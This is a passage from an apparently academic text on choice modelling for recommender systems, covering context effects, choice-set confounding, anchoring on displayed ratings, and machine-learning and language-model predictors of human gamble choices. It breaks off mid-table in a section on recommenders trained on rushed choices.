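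- **Compromise effect:** people favour whichever option lies between two extremes. In an example from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander (2017), in *Comparison-Based Choices*, people tend to choose a good $15 product when the alternatives are a mediocre one at $10 and an excellent one at $20. When the options cost $15, $20 and $25, more of them choose the one at $20.
- **Similarity effect:** an option takes more of its share from similar options than from different ones. If a comedy and an action film each get 50% of choices, adding a second, nearly identical action film might give 50%, 25% and 25%, where a logit model would predict a third each.

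Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, extend the logit model to allow for such patterns. Every option in the set can raise or lower the utility of every other option, and these pulls add up. In a form equivalent to theirs,

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{\exp\left(u_i + \sum_{j \in C,\, j \neq i} p_{ij}\right)}{\sum_{k \in C} \exp\left(u_k + \sum_{j \in C,\, j \neq k} p_{kj}\right)}$$

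where p with the subscript ij is the pull of option j on option i. Suppose A and B both have a utility of 0, so each gets half of the choices. The shop then adds a decoy with a utility of −3 that pulls B up by 0.6. The exponentials are 1 for A, 1.82 for B and 0.05 for the decoy, so A gets about 35%, B 63% and the decoy 2%. Almost nobody buys the decoy, but it moves 13% of all customers to B. Without the pull, A and B would get 49% each.

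Negative pulls produce the similarity effect. If each action film lowers the other's utility by 0.69, the exponentials are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives the 50%, 25% and 25% above.

The number of pulls grows roughly with the square of the number of items. For 20 items, a logit model has 19 free parameters and the model with pulls has 379, while a model that allowed any pattern of choice in every possible set would have more than nine million. A catalogue of 10,000 items would need about 100 million pulls. Seshadri and colleagues reduce this by giving each item two short lists of numbers, one for how it affects other items and one for how they affect it. The pull of one item on another is the dot product of the first item's list for affecting others and the second item's list for being affected, much as older recommenders score a user and an item. With ten numbers in each list, 10,000 items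 need 200,000 parameters.

This model is particularly difficult to use with recommenders, because many of them always display the same number of items, and Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size can never identify the pulls. If the shop always shows A, B and the decoy together, a model in which B is better than A by 0.6 and the decoy has no effect fits the shares of 35%, 63% and 2% equally well. But the two explanations predict different choices once the shop removes the decoy. Standard software will still return an answer, because it usually penalises large parameters and so picks the smallest pulls that fit. To identify the pulls, the service has to vary how many options it shows, and which ones.

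### From items to features

Tomlinson and Benson model pulls between features, such as price and star rating, instead of pulls between individual items. Every feature has a basic weight, which shifts with the average features of the choice set:

$$u_i(C) = (\theta + A\,\bar{x}_C) \cdot x_i$$

Here x_i is the vector of item i's features, x̄_C is the average of the feature vectors in the choice set C, θ holds the base weights, and the matrix A determines how much each average shifts each weight. With five features, the model has 30 parameters (5 in θ and 25 in A) regardless of how many hotels the site lists, and it can make predictions for a new hotel.

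The most trustworthy example from Tomlinson and Benson is a survey in which 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi drawn at random from a hundred. Tomlinson and Benson treated each person's top-ranked kind as the choice. People with oilier menus showed a stronger aversion to oily sushi. The estimated shift of −0.26 means that when a menu is one standard deviation oilier, the odds of choosing a piece over one that is one standard deviation less oily fall by about 23%. The effect is plausibly causal because menus were assigned at random, regardless of taste. However, adding terms for these menu effects did not improve predictions for new people.

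Their model fitted significantly better than plain logit in four of seven general datasets and in all thirteen datasets on how people form links in social networks. The gains in prediction varied. In one network of bitcoin traders, the model ranked the person's actual choice 24% closer to the top than logit did. On 276,593 Expedia hotel bookings, the improvement was highly significant but moved the booked hotel up by about a fifth of a place in a list of 38.

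*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to capture effects that involve several options at once. Each layer summarises the whole choice set and uses the summary to adjust every option's utility, so the number of layers limits how many options can interact. A decoy effect appears as one option raising another's utility, and a similarity effect as one option lowering another's. The compromise effect appears as an increase in the middle option's utility that occurs only when both extremes are present. An analyst can check this by showing the middle option with just one of the extremes.

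Zhang and colleagues score models by how well they predict choices held back from training. The table converts each model's score into the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the options people chose.

| Dataset | Choices | Plain logit | Earlier context model | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings at one hotel | 2,310 | 46.1% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| San Francisco, trips to work | 5,029 | 38.7% | 44.2% | 44.6% |
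| San Francisco, shopping trips | 3,157 | 17.8% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| London, all trips | 81,086 | 42.1% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| Expedia hotel searches | 275,609 | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.0% |

The earlier model in the first three rows uses pairwise effects between options, and the one in the last two rows is a more flexible version of Tomlinson and Benson's. These simpler models achieve most of the improvement over plain logit. On the shopping trips, a version of DeepHalo that allowed only second-order effects, in which up to two other options jointly affect a third, fitted almost exactly as well as the full one. Some of the gains also come from sources other than context. In London, a neural network with no context effects reached 50.5% only by using features such as cost and travel time more flexibly.

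### When the recommender chooses the options

The San Francisco figures have a more serious problem. Seshadri and colleagues used the same surveys to reject the plain logit model, finding that chance alone would produce so large a departure from it only about one time in ten million. But Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, argue that the departure probably comes from differences between travellers. In the commuting data, having the option to cycle seems to make driving alone more attractive. Among people who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72% drove alone, compared with 83% of those who could also cycle.

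More likely, the two groups had different circumstances. Researchers had inferred each person's options from the survey, listing walking, for example, only if the destination was less than four miles away. When Tomlinson and colleagues ignored the travellers' characteristics, adding context effects raised the log-likelihood on the commuting data by 85, far more than expected by chance. Once they included those characteristics, the improvement shrank to 20, which chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.08). For shopping trips, it fell from 96 to 29 (p = 0.36). The forecasts in the table did improve, but this is weak evidence that one travel option changes how people feel about another.

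They call this choice-set confounding, and recommenders are an extreme case of it because they pick options to suit the user. In their example, cat people and dog people choose a pet. Cat people choose a dog a quarter of the time and dog people three quarters of the time, whether or not a fish is on offer. There are 400 cat people and 1,200 dog people. Three quarters of the cat people see only a cat and a dog, while three quarters of the dog people see a fish as well.

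| Options | Cat people | Dog people | Number choosing a dog | Share | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 300 | 300 | 75 + 225 = 300 | 50% | 62.5% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 100 | 900 | 25 + 675 = 700 | 70% | 62.5% |

The fish appears to make dogs more popular, although it has no effect on anyone. The last column corrects this by weighting each person by one over the chance that someone like them would see those options. The 300 cat people in the first row had a 3/4 chance of seeing its options, so they count as 400. The 300 dog people had a 1/4 chance, so they count as 1,200. The second row has the same weighted totals, so the fish no longer appears to have an effect.

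This is the same method as weighting clicks by position, and it requires two conditions. First, the analyst must have all the information about users that influenced which options they saw. Outsiders rarely have this, but a platform can log exactly what its own recommender used. Second, every kind of user must have some chance of seeing every choice set. If dog people always saw the fish, no weighting could be used to estimate what they would choose without it.

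Another correction is to include the user's characteristics in the utilities, so that the model compares similar users with each other. This works if those characteristics fully describe tastes, which is a stronger requirement. Using both corrections together gives the right answer if either set of assumptions holds, though the estimates will be noisier. When the log has no information about users, Tomlinson and colleagues group people by the options they saw and fit a separate logit model to each group. On data from an online shop, this described purchases much better than a standard model that inferred groups from the purchases alone, but the method can't make predictions for people who aren't in the data.

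In the Expedia bookings, context effects remained strong after Tomlinson and colleagues added user characteristics, but these were facts such as the number of children in the party, which hardly describe someone's taste in hotels. Weighting had a clearer effect, dramatically reducing customers' estimated aversion to high prices and shrinking the effects involving price without eliminating them. The researchers' explanation is that Expedia already shows people hotels in the right place and of the right quality, so most of them then pick the cheapest. A model fitted to these bookings without weighting would treat price as almost the only thing customers care about, and would do badly if the site began to show a wider range of hotels.

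### The shape of the random error

An apparent context effect can also come from the logit model's assumption about noise. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) compares the logit model with the exponomial model, which assumes a different distribution for the random part of utility. Both models can predict that 88.1% of people choose a strong option over a weak one. When a third option of middling appeal is added and 24.5% choose it, the logit model predicts 66.5% for the strong option and 9.0% for the weak one. The exponomial model predicts 70.2% and 5.3%, because the third option takes a larger fraction of the weak option's share than of the strong option's.

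If people follow the exponomial pattern, an analyst who fits logit with pulls will estimate that the third option has a pull of 0.58 in favour of the strong one, almost the same as the decoy's pull on B, even though no such pull exists. A rise in an option's total share is better evidence of a pull, because no model with fixed utilities and random error can make an option more popular by adding a rival. B's share rose from 50% to 63% in the decoy example, whereas the strong option lost share here.

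Krause and Oosterhuis learn the shape of the noise from the data. Their method builds it from a few smooth S-shaped curves, and learns the curves' weights and widths together with the users' tastes. They tested it on 500 simulated users who chose from sets of four items, with three shapes of noise. All the choice models ranked items almost equally well when the sets were random, but the models that assumed the wrong shape were much worse at predicting choice probabilities over a whole catalogue.

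The shape also affected ranking when the competition was uneven. In one test, 25 items appeared either only beside the most popular items or only beside the least popular. People's liking for the 25 items was the same in both cases, so their ranks should not have changed. Under exponomial-type noise, the logit model moved them by an average of 6.4 places and the new method by 1.6. A recommender that keeps showing good films next to other good films could misjudge them similarly. The evidence comes only from simulations with up to 500 choices per user. The method also assumes that the noise is independent across items, so it cannot represent a decoy effect.

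### Displayed ratings and other frames

Seshadri and colleagues recount a framing experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people could save $5 on a purchase by driving 20 minutes. People were more willing to go when the item cost $10 than when it cost $120, although the drive and the savings were the same. A model with one fixed weight on money can't reproduce this, so the weight has to depend on the item's price.

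Recommenders also frame items when they display predicted ratings. In laboratory experiments for *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a rating that supposedly came from a recommender, then had them watch a television programme and rate it. People's own ratings moved towards the displayed one, an effect known as anchoring. The shift was proportional to how far the experimenters had distorted the displayed rating, and it depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

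A simple model treats the user's rating r as a mixture of the rating t they would give unprompted and the displayed rating s:

$$r = (1-k)\,t + k\,s$$

If the user's true rating t is 3.0 stars, the displayed prediction s is 4.0 and the anchoring strength k is 0.3, the user gives 3.3. The recommender's measured error is then 0.7 stars instead of 1.0, so anchoring makes the system seem more accurate than it is. The next version of the model also learns from the 3.3 rating.

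A service that always displays 4.0 for this programme can't estimate k, because the rating of 3.3 fits an unprompted rating of 3.0 with k = 0.3, but also 3.3 with no anchoring and 2.6 with k = 0.5. If the service hides the displayed rating from a random group of similar users, the average of their own ratings gives t, and k follows from the formula. This is also more honest than displaying false ratings. Rounding is another source of variation in the displayed rating. On a site that rounds to the nearest half star, predictions of 3.74 and 3.76 appear as 3.5 and 4.0, so users see different numbers for programmes with nearly identical predictions.

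A logit model can include other features of the display, such as a "popular" badge, a default or a larger picture, as extra terms in the item's utility. Suppose a service puts the badge on a film for a random half of users, and 30% of them choose it, compared with 20% of the others. The badge's coefficient is the difference in log-odds, about 0.54. If the badge appears only on the best-selling films, and always on them, its effect can't be separated from the films' appeal, as with the clip that was always on top.

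As with the savings-plan defaults, the size of an effect doesn't show why people responded. A higher rating after a high prediction could mean that the person enjoyed the programme more, or only that they reported their enjoyment differently. To tell which, a service could check whether people who saw the higher prediction were also more likely to watch the next episode.

### A procedure for fitting these effects

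1. Log what was on the screen. Record each item's slot, badge, displayed rating and default setting, and how far the user scrolled, so that items which never came into view stay out of the choice set. Also save the user data that the recommender relied on and the probability with which it chose that display.
2. Randomise a small share of sessions, perhaps 1%. Swap items between slots, vary the number of items, leave one out at random and hide some ratings. Make these changes independently of one another so that the analyst can separate their effects.
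3. Fit a plain logit model with user characteristics. It is the standard that every more complicated model has to beat, and without the characteristics a context term may pick up differences between users.
4. Add terms one at a time, beginning with position and display, then context effects between features, and pulls between individual items only where the data contain enough different sets. Try a different shape of noise before interpreting a small pull as psychology.
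5. Test on whole choice sets that the model has never encountered, including randomised ones. In simulations by Tomlinson and colleagues, the more closely the options matched users' tastes, the better a plain logit model predicted choices from similar sets and the worse it predicted choices from random ones. A test on the recommender's own lists would have favoured the most misleading models.
6. Decide which terms to remove when using the model to recommend. Setting the slot effect to zero is usually safe, since a film is no better for being at the top. A badge that tells people something true may deserve to keep its effect, and the builder should write down the reason for either decision.

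## Training flexible models on large choice datasets

To build the models of present bias, position and framing in the previous sections, an analyst names a bias and writes an equation for it. The alternative is to train a flexible model, such as a neural network, to learn the patterns from thousands of choices. Psychologists have tested this mostly on gambles, because a few numbers describe a gamble completely and an experimenter can generate as many gambles as training requires.

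### Prospect theory

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical problem. A person chooses between $27 for sure and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The gamble's expected value is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 92 = $31.70, so someone who cared only about the average would take it. Expected utility theory replaces each amount x with its utility u(x), so an extra dollar can count for less when the amount is already large.

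Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, is the usual benchmark for predicting such choices. It allows different value curves for gains and losses, and it replaces each probability p with a decision weight π(p):

$$V = \sum_i \pi(p_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives a common formula for the weights. In its simplest version,

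$$\pi(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

With γ = 0.6, a 10% chance counts as 21% and a 90% chance as 79%. If the chooser values money at face value, the gamble is now worth about $39 to them, because the unlikely $92 counts for about twice as much as it should.

### Constrained and free networks

The largest public collection of such choices is choices13k. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the dataset contains over 240,000 judgements on more than 13,000 problems. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

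*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compares more and less constrained networks on almost 10,000 of these problems. The expected utility model keeps the theory's formula but uses a small network to learn the curve u that best fits the choices. The prospect theory model uses a second network to learn π as well. A less constrained network can assign any value to a gamble, but must value each gamble separately. The least constrained network takes both gambles as input and predicts the choice directly, so the value of one can depend on the other. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) explains the method.

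When trained on the full dataset, the least constrained network outperformed every existing theory. A structured model called Mixture of Theories matched its performance with far less data. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* says that in this model, people combine strategies from earlier theories depending on features of the gamble, such as its largest and smallest payoffs.

Researchers usually score these models by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between the predicted and observed shares of people who choose an option. Zhu and colleagues cite an MSE of 0.0204 for prospect theory with curves learned by a neural network and 0.0113 for Mixture of Theories. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 14 and 11 percentage points.

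### Theory as an input

An unconstrained network does much worse with little data. In the choice prediction competition CPC18, entrants trained on 210 problems and predicted people's choices in 60 new ones. People chose repeatedly and saw the results of earlier choices, and in some problems they did not know the odds. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the winning entry, which combined psychology and machine learning.

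The hybrid builds on BEAST, a psychological model in which people respond mainly to expected value and the chance of regretting their choice, while four weaker tendencies also influence them. An earlier hybrid represented these six mechanisms as 13 numerical features. The winning team gave a gradient boosting algorithm these features, a description of each gamble, and BEAST's forecast. The algorithm adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it.

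Plonsky and colleagues express accuracy as an equivalent number of observations. The winner scored 23.7, which means that it predicted a person's choice about as well as the average choice of 24 other people facing the same problem. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th of 20. An entry based on BEAST with no machine learning scored 22.7 and came second, and the gap between it and the winner could easily be due to chance. The winner's forecasts also had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's. Machine learning was therefore much more accurate here when combined with behavioural theory, but the combination was little better than a good theory alone.

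The choice of theory made a large difference. On gambles with known odds and no feedback, BEAST alone scored 15.2 and the best version of prospect theory scored 7.2. Feeding each theory's forecast into a machine-learning model raised the scores only to 16.8 and 7.6. BEAST had an advantage because its parameters were also fitted to other kinds of problem, but prospect theory was designed to explain this kind of gamble. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* argues that a research community can keep the same assumptions for decades even when different assumptions would predict better, and that open competitions help to expose this.

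Bourgin and colleagues instead add theory by training a network on artificial choices generated by a psychological model, then continuing to train it on real ones. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that a network trained only on the 90 training problems of an earlier competition memorised them and failed on all others. When the network was trained on artificial BEAST choices first, its MSE on new problems from that competition was 0.0053, about half of BEAST's 0.0098.

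*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the competition paper, reports that the winning hybrid, now called BEAST-GB, also beats neural networks trained on extensive data. Theory can therefore still help when data are plentiful.

### Centaur and other fine-tuned language models

All of these models require the gamble as a list of numbers. A language model can read a task in the same words as a participant, so one model can learn from many different experiments. The best-known example is Centaur, released in its final form in 2025. Its developers wrote out psychology experiments as text, choice by choice, with data from more than 60,000 participants. They then fine-tuned a language model, which means they continued its training, on this text. They marked each human response, and only errors in predicting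 the marked responses change the model, so it learns to predict what people did rather than the wording of the instructions.

According to Zhu and colleagues, Centaur predicted behaviour better than the models psychologists built for particular tasks. It also did well on kinds of task missing from its training data, including one that required planning several steps ahead. Smaller models and models without the fine-tuning did so less consistently. Critics reply that Centaur can match people's responses without sharing the processes behind them. Its training data include gambles from choices13k and CPC18, so success on a new type of task is stronger evidence of generality than success on gambles.

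Zhu and colleagues tested Centaur's training method on choices13k alone, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,462 held-out problems, its MSE was 0.0155, compared with 0.0144 for ordinary fine-tuning, and the differences between methods could be due to chance. Both methods had lower error than prospect theory with curves learned by a neural network and higher error than Mixture of Theories, although the figures for those two models come from a separate test.

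A third method scored 0.0148 and also produced explanations. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave a forecast and received a reward of one minus the error. If it forecast that 60% of people would take a gamble and 71% did, the reward was 0.89. After training, the reasoning mentioned psychological factors and biases more often. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of an artificial chooser that always maximised expected value, the reasoning changed to match the new choices. The explanations therefore depend on the data, but an explanation that helps a model forecast a choice may still not describe how the person made it.

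### Lotteries described in words

People choosing a film or a pair of headphones rarely see probabilities. They read a title, a description and perhaps a review. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) studied gambles presented more like this. A language model described the lotteries in 1,000 pairs without using numbers, and about 31 people chose from each pair, with a bonus that depended on the result.

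Describing options in words instead of numbers can change which one is reasonable to choose. In one example, an option that pays 1 for sure is plainly worse than one that pays 5 with a probability of 23% and 2 otherwise. In the verbal version, the first option is described as appealing "for its consistency" and the second as suiting people who enjoy risk, so choosing the first becomes reasonable.

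Marantz and Plonsky trained models on 900 pairs and tested them on the other 100.

| Method | MSE | Typical miss, in percentage points | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on verbal and numerical lotteries | 0.0110 | 10 | 88% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on verbal lotteries | 0.0121 | 11 | 87% |
| GPT-4o, first trained on artificial BEAST choices | 0.0123 | 11 | 85% |
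| Network using a language model's numerical summaries of the texts | 0.0138 | 12 | 89% |
| Language model answering as a participant | 0.0170 | 13 | 87% |
| The same, with personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 | 15 | 81% |
| BEAST features that a language model extracted from the texts | 0.0395 | 20 | 73% |

Even a perfect model would typically miss by about 9 points on an evenly divided pair, because the average of 31 people varies by that much. The best models may therefore be close to this limit. Theory did not help with verbal lotteries, and the method that relied on it most did worst. Marantz and Plonsky suggest that features designed for numbers may lose much of what a text conveys. BEAST was the only theory they tested, so a theory about how people read descriptions might do better.

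On numerical lotteries from choices13k, BEAST-GB still had a lower MSE than a fine-tuned GPT-4o (0.0094 against 0.0104). That difference is small for a test on 104 problems, and language models have improved a lot since GPT-4o.

The identification problem described earlier recurs in a different form in the verbal dataset. Some descriptions deliberately stress a lottery's advantages and others its disadvantages, but each lottery appears with only one description, and the models were given only the descriptions, not the payoffs. If 70% of people choose an option, such a model can't separate the appeal of the lottery itself from the effect of a flattering description. A shop could separate the two by showing random groups of customers different descriptions of the same product.

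### Compact formulas from choices13k

A flexible model can predict well without anyone knowing what it has learned. Symbolic regression tries to avoid this by searching for a short formula that fits the data. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026) applies it to 8,931 problems from the choices13k dataset. The program varies and combines formulas, keeps the ones that fit best for their length, and uses a language model to suggest new ideas for the cases that remain hard to predict.

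| What the formula does | Complexity | MSE | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same forecast for every problem | 2 | 0.0488 | 50.4% |
| Compares expected values | 10 | 0.0256 | 77.2% |
| Compares expected utilities | 14 | 0.0221 | 81.3% |
| Compares values from prospect theory | 30 | 0.0200 | 82.4% |
| Also gives each option's advantage its own weight | 38 | 0.0190 | 81.1% |

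The prospect theory formula has only eight fitted constants but does about as well as the version in which a neural network learns the curves without a fixed form. The shape of those curves therefore seems to explain little of the remaining error. Mixture of Theories reaches a lower error, 0.0113, by letting the strategy change with the gamble, which none of these short formulas captures. The rediscovery of expected utility and prospect theory is less remarkable because the language model that suggested ideas was presumably trained on text about both.

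*OptScientist (2026)* describes a program that builds variables from theories of risk, framing and learning from feedback, then searches the CPC18 data for a formula that combines them. A recommender team could likewise supply an item's slot, the delay before its benefits and the user's recent viewing as candidate variables, and let the program search for the formula.

### What to keep out of training

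*OptScientist* splits its data at random by observation, so the person and the gamble in a test choice may both also appear in training. The test therefore measures how well a formula predicts missing choices in an existing record, which is like predicting another click by a known user on a familiar kind of page.

*Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (Chen, Weng and colleagues, 2022) used 77,120 gamble choices by 1,205 people. One model learned a list of numbers for each person from their past choices, much as a recommender does for a user. New people are harder to predict because they have no past choices, so a second model used their answers to open questions, such as which topics interest them. Adding individual information improved predictions, and the learned models beat a standard behavioural model with four parameters per person.

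Most of the other scores in this section measure how well a model predicts the average choice of a group. If half of a group chooses each option, everyone may be undecided, or half may always prefer one option and half the other. A forecast of 50% is perfect in both cases, but a recommender system must distinguish between them.

To test a model on new problems, an analyst has to keep every copy of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data, as Zhu and colleagues did. A recommender team can test on new categories of item as well as new choice sets by keeping whole categories out of training.

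The hardest test changes the setting. Thomas and colleagues trained models on laboratory choices or on choices13k and tested them on both.

| Model | MSE on new laboratory gambles | MSE on new choices13k gambles |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0098 | 0.0253 |
| Network trained on laboratory choices | 0.0053 | 0.0277 |
| The same network with added decision noise | 0.0143 | 0.0153 |
| Network trained on choices13k | 0.0138 | 0.0100 |

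Both networks had first trained on artificial BEAST choices. Each predicted choices well in its own setting but badly in the other, although the tasks were almost identical. The online workers' choices were split closer to 50/50, even when one gamble was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues added noise to the laboratory network by assuming that some people guess and the rest choose less consistently, and this explained more than half of the discrepancy. The network trained on the bigger dataset had apparently learned the online workers' carelessness as if it were a general feature of human decision-making. A recommender trained on the choices of people half-watching a feed on the train could similarly mispredict what they want to watch on television at home.

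### Completeness and restrictiveness

An MSE of 0.02 may be excellent or poor, depending on how predictable people are. Liang describes a measure by Fudenberg and colleagues that takes this into account. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive forecast that a model achieves:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{naive error} - \text{model's error}}{\text{naive error} - \text{lowest possible error}}$$

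Suppose a forecast that gives every film the same chance of a click has an error of 0.040, the model has an error of 0.025, and the best possible forecast has an error of 0.020. The model removes 0.015 of the 0.020 that could be removed, so its completeness is 75%. In an experiment with many choices for each problem, predicting the average choice for each problem gives roughly the lowest possible error. A feed rarely repeats a situation exactly, so an analyst has to use the error of the best flexible model instead.

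On choices13k, comparing expected values is about 62% complete and the prospect theory formula is about 77% complete, with the constant forecast as the naive model and Mixture of Theories as the best model. These figures are rough because the errors come from different test sets.

If completeness is low, a better model could be built from the same data, but if it is high, further progress requires new variables. For example, if a log leaves out the time of day, a model can be 100% complete and still be unable to distinguish a considered choice at noon from an impulsive one at midnight.

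A model may also score well because it is flexible enough to fit any data. To check, Fudenberg and colleagues generate random patterns of behaviour, fit the model to each one and compare its average error with that of a simple baseline. The resulting measure, restrictiveness, is 0 if the model can fit any pattern and 1 if it fits random patterns no better than the baseline does. Prospect theory has a restrictiveness of only 0.28 when people put a cash value on lotteries with two outcomes, so its good fit there is weak evidence that people distort probabilities as the theory supposes. The theory rules out more behaviour when lotteries have more outcomes, so a good fit to those lotteries is stronger evidence.

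The planners of Armstrong and Mindermann would score 0 on this test because they can turn any reward into any behaviour. A team that estimates a user's tastes together with a flexible bias model should run the test by fitting the same model to random clicks. If it fits them nearly as well as real clicks, the team can learn very little about its users from the estimated bias.

### Where theory still helps

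Theory helps most when data are scarce, as in CPC18, and when a model has to predict outside the conditions it learned from. Liang reports a comparison by Andrews and colleagues in which flexible models beat economic models within a setting but did worse in new settings with different lotteries. Economic models are less reliable when people themselves behave differently. BEAST transferred almost as badly to the online workers as the laboratory network did, because the online workers differed from the laboratory participants in how carefully they chose.

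Theory also lets an analyst change one factor and leave the rest alone. To predict how people would choose without distorting probabilities, an analyst can set π(p) equal to p in a prospect theory model and keep u the same. The most flexible network has no separate component for the distortion. It might predict choices well for every display in its training data, but an analyst couldn't use it to predict what a user would choose without the impulse.

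### From gambles to feeds and shops

In a standard gamble, someone chooses between two options with stated payoffs, and the experimenter picks the pair without regard to the person's tastes. A feed instead offers many items of unknown quality that a recommender has selected for the user. Most gambles also pay soon after the choice, so even a perfect model of them would contain no estimate of present bias. The parameters in this section are therefore poor starting values for a model of viewing or shopping.

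Some findings are more likely to carry over. Plonsky and colleagues note that seeing results strongly affects people's choices even when they already know the exact odds. BEAST may succeed because it builds on this response to experience, and feeds constantly provide such experience.

The same method of building a hybrid should also work for recommender systems. A team can calculate forecasts from a position model, a β–δ model and a model of context effects, then give them to a flexible model along with the raw features. The team should compare the result with each theory alone and with a model that has no theoretical inputs. If the flexible model outperforms these alternatives on ordinary logs but does worse than them in randomised sessions, it has probably learned patterns that the old recommender created in the logs.

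### Language models as simulated users

A language model that can answer as a participant could also stand in for users, so a team could test a recommender before real people see it. Marantz and Plonsky's work on verbal lotteries gives some indication of how closely such answers match human choices. They had each language model agent choose one lottery from each of 50 pairs, averaged the answers, and used a regression to predict human choices from the averages. Without fine-tuning, the agents identified the majority's choice 87% of the time, as often as the fine-tuned GPT-4o. But their MSE was 40% higher, so they tended to be less accurate about the size of the majority.

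A team studying bias usually needs to know its size. Marantz and Plonsky also cite research showing that language models tend to be more rational than people. Telling the agents to imitate human tendencies, such as special sensitivity to losses, made the predictions worse.

In the earlier position example, the comedy clip in the top slot had a relevance of 12%. The documentary in the third slot got clicks 8% of the time but had a relevance of 16%, because users saw the third slot half as often as the top one. Suppose simulated users read lists more patiently and see the third slot 90% as often as the top one. A team that relied on these simulated users would estimate the documentary's relevance at 8.9% and leave the clip on top, even if the simulation matched the total number of clicks.

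A team can catch this error by running the same randomised experiment on real and simulated users and comparing the effects. It should test each bias it cares about separately, such as the effect of a slot, a default or a displayed rating, because simulated users that respond realistically to one may ignore another. The tests should also cover choices for tonight and for next week, because simulated users who always keep to their watchlists would hide any harm a recommender does to people who don't.

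## Testing whether a recommender represents motives

Two recommenders can predict the same clicks equally well for different reasons. One might contain separate estimates of how much a viewer enjoys each film and how strongly the viewer favours immediate rewards, while the other might contain only a summary of what similar viewers picked at the same time of day. Their predictions can diverge when the service changes, for example if it starts asking viewers to choose next week's film today. A reviewer can use three tests to look for this difference.

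### Separation, intervention and removal

A recommender passes the separation test if it has one internal variable for what the user values and another for whatever distorts the choice. A β–δ model passes because its formula includes both variables. In a neural network, an analyst has to search thousands of internal numbers for them. Analysts often use a probe, a simple formula trained to take those numbers and estimate a quantity, such as how much a viewer likes documentaries. If the probe succeeds, the network contains that information, but its predictions may not depend on it.

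The intervention test checks that dependence by changing one variable, leaving the others alone, and comparing the new predictions with what a theory of the motive implies. For example, the viewer with a β of 0.5 picks the light film over the documentary 62% of the time when choosing for tonight. If the analyst sets β to 1, the prediction should fall to 12%. The prediction for a light comedy against an equally light thriller should stay the same, because all of their rewards come during viewing. If that prediction also changes, the variable is probably tracking something else, such as a taste for comedy.

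In the removal test, the reviewer weakens the bias by giving users more time or having them choose in advance, then checks whether the recommender predicts what they do. When choosing for next week, the same viewer picks the light film only 27% of the time. A recommender that still predicts about 60% has modeled the impulse as a taste. Choices for tonight alone don't show how people choose in advance, so the training data should include some advance choices, but none from the genres in the test.

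A recommender can easily pass any one of these tests without representing motives, but passing all three with new items is much harder. An engineer can label any two variables "taste" and "impulse", and many such splits fit the same behaviour. A formula based on a theory will respond as the theory predicts, even if the theory is wrong about people. A recommender that already has data on a user's choices under both conditions can simply reproduce those choices.

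### Recommenders trained on rushed choices

The most direct evidence that a recommender can learn an automatic bias as a preference comes from Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*. They study people's tendency to favour members of their own group, which psychologists find is stronger in snap decisions. In their model, someone clicks on an item with probability

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(1-bg)}}$$

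where u is the item's utility, g is 1 if it comes from an out-group member and 0 otherwise, and b is the strength of the bias, which is larger when people choose quickly. With u = 1, people click on an own-group item 73% of the time. They click on an equally good out-group item 69% of the time if b is 0.2 and 60% if b is 0.6. A recommender that ranks by clicks will therefore push out-group items down, and push them further if it learned from fast choices.

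The formula is an illustration and would give wrong results in a real feed. When people click on an item less than half the time, u is negative, so multiplying it by 1 − b raises the predicted popularity of out-group items. An analyst fitting such a model should subtract the bias from u instead.

In the laboratory experiments, participants chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review and the name of an invented recommender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so differences between films couldn't explain a preference for certain names. They counted a recommender as own-group if the name suggested the participant's race or gender. The researchers told half of the participants that they had only five minutes and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others were told that they had plenty of time, 15 minutes, and saw a clock that moved slowly.

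Agan and colleagues then trained a separate recommender on each kind of choice. Each recommender was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and used ten facts about the film, the participant and the person recommending the film. Each was trained on data from 70% of the participants and ranked films for the rest.

| Experiment | Condition | Own-group lead in people's choices (percentage points) | Own-group lead in the trained recommender's ranking (places) |
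|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 981 Americans | Unrushed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
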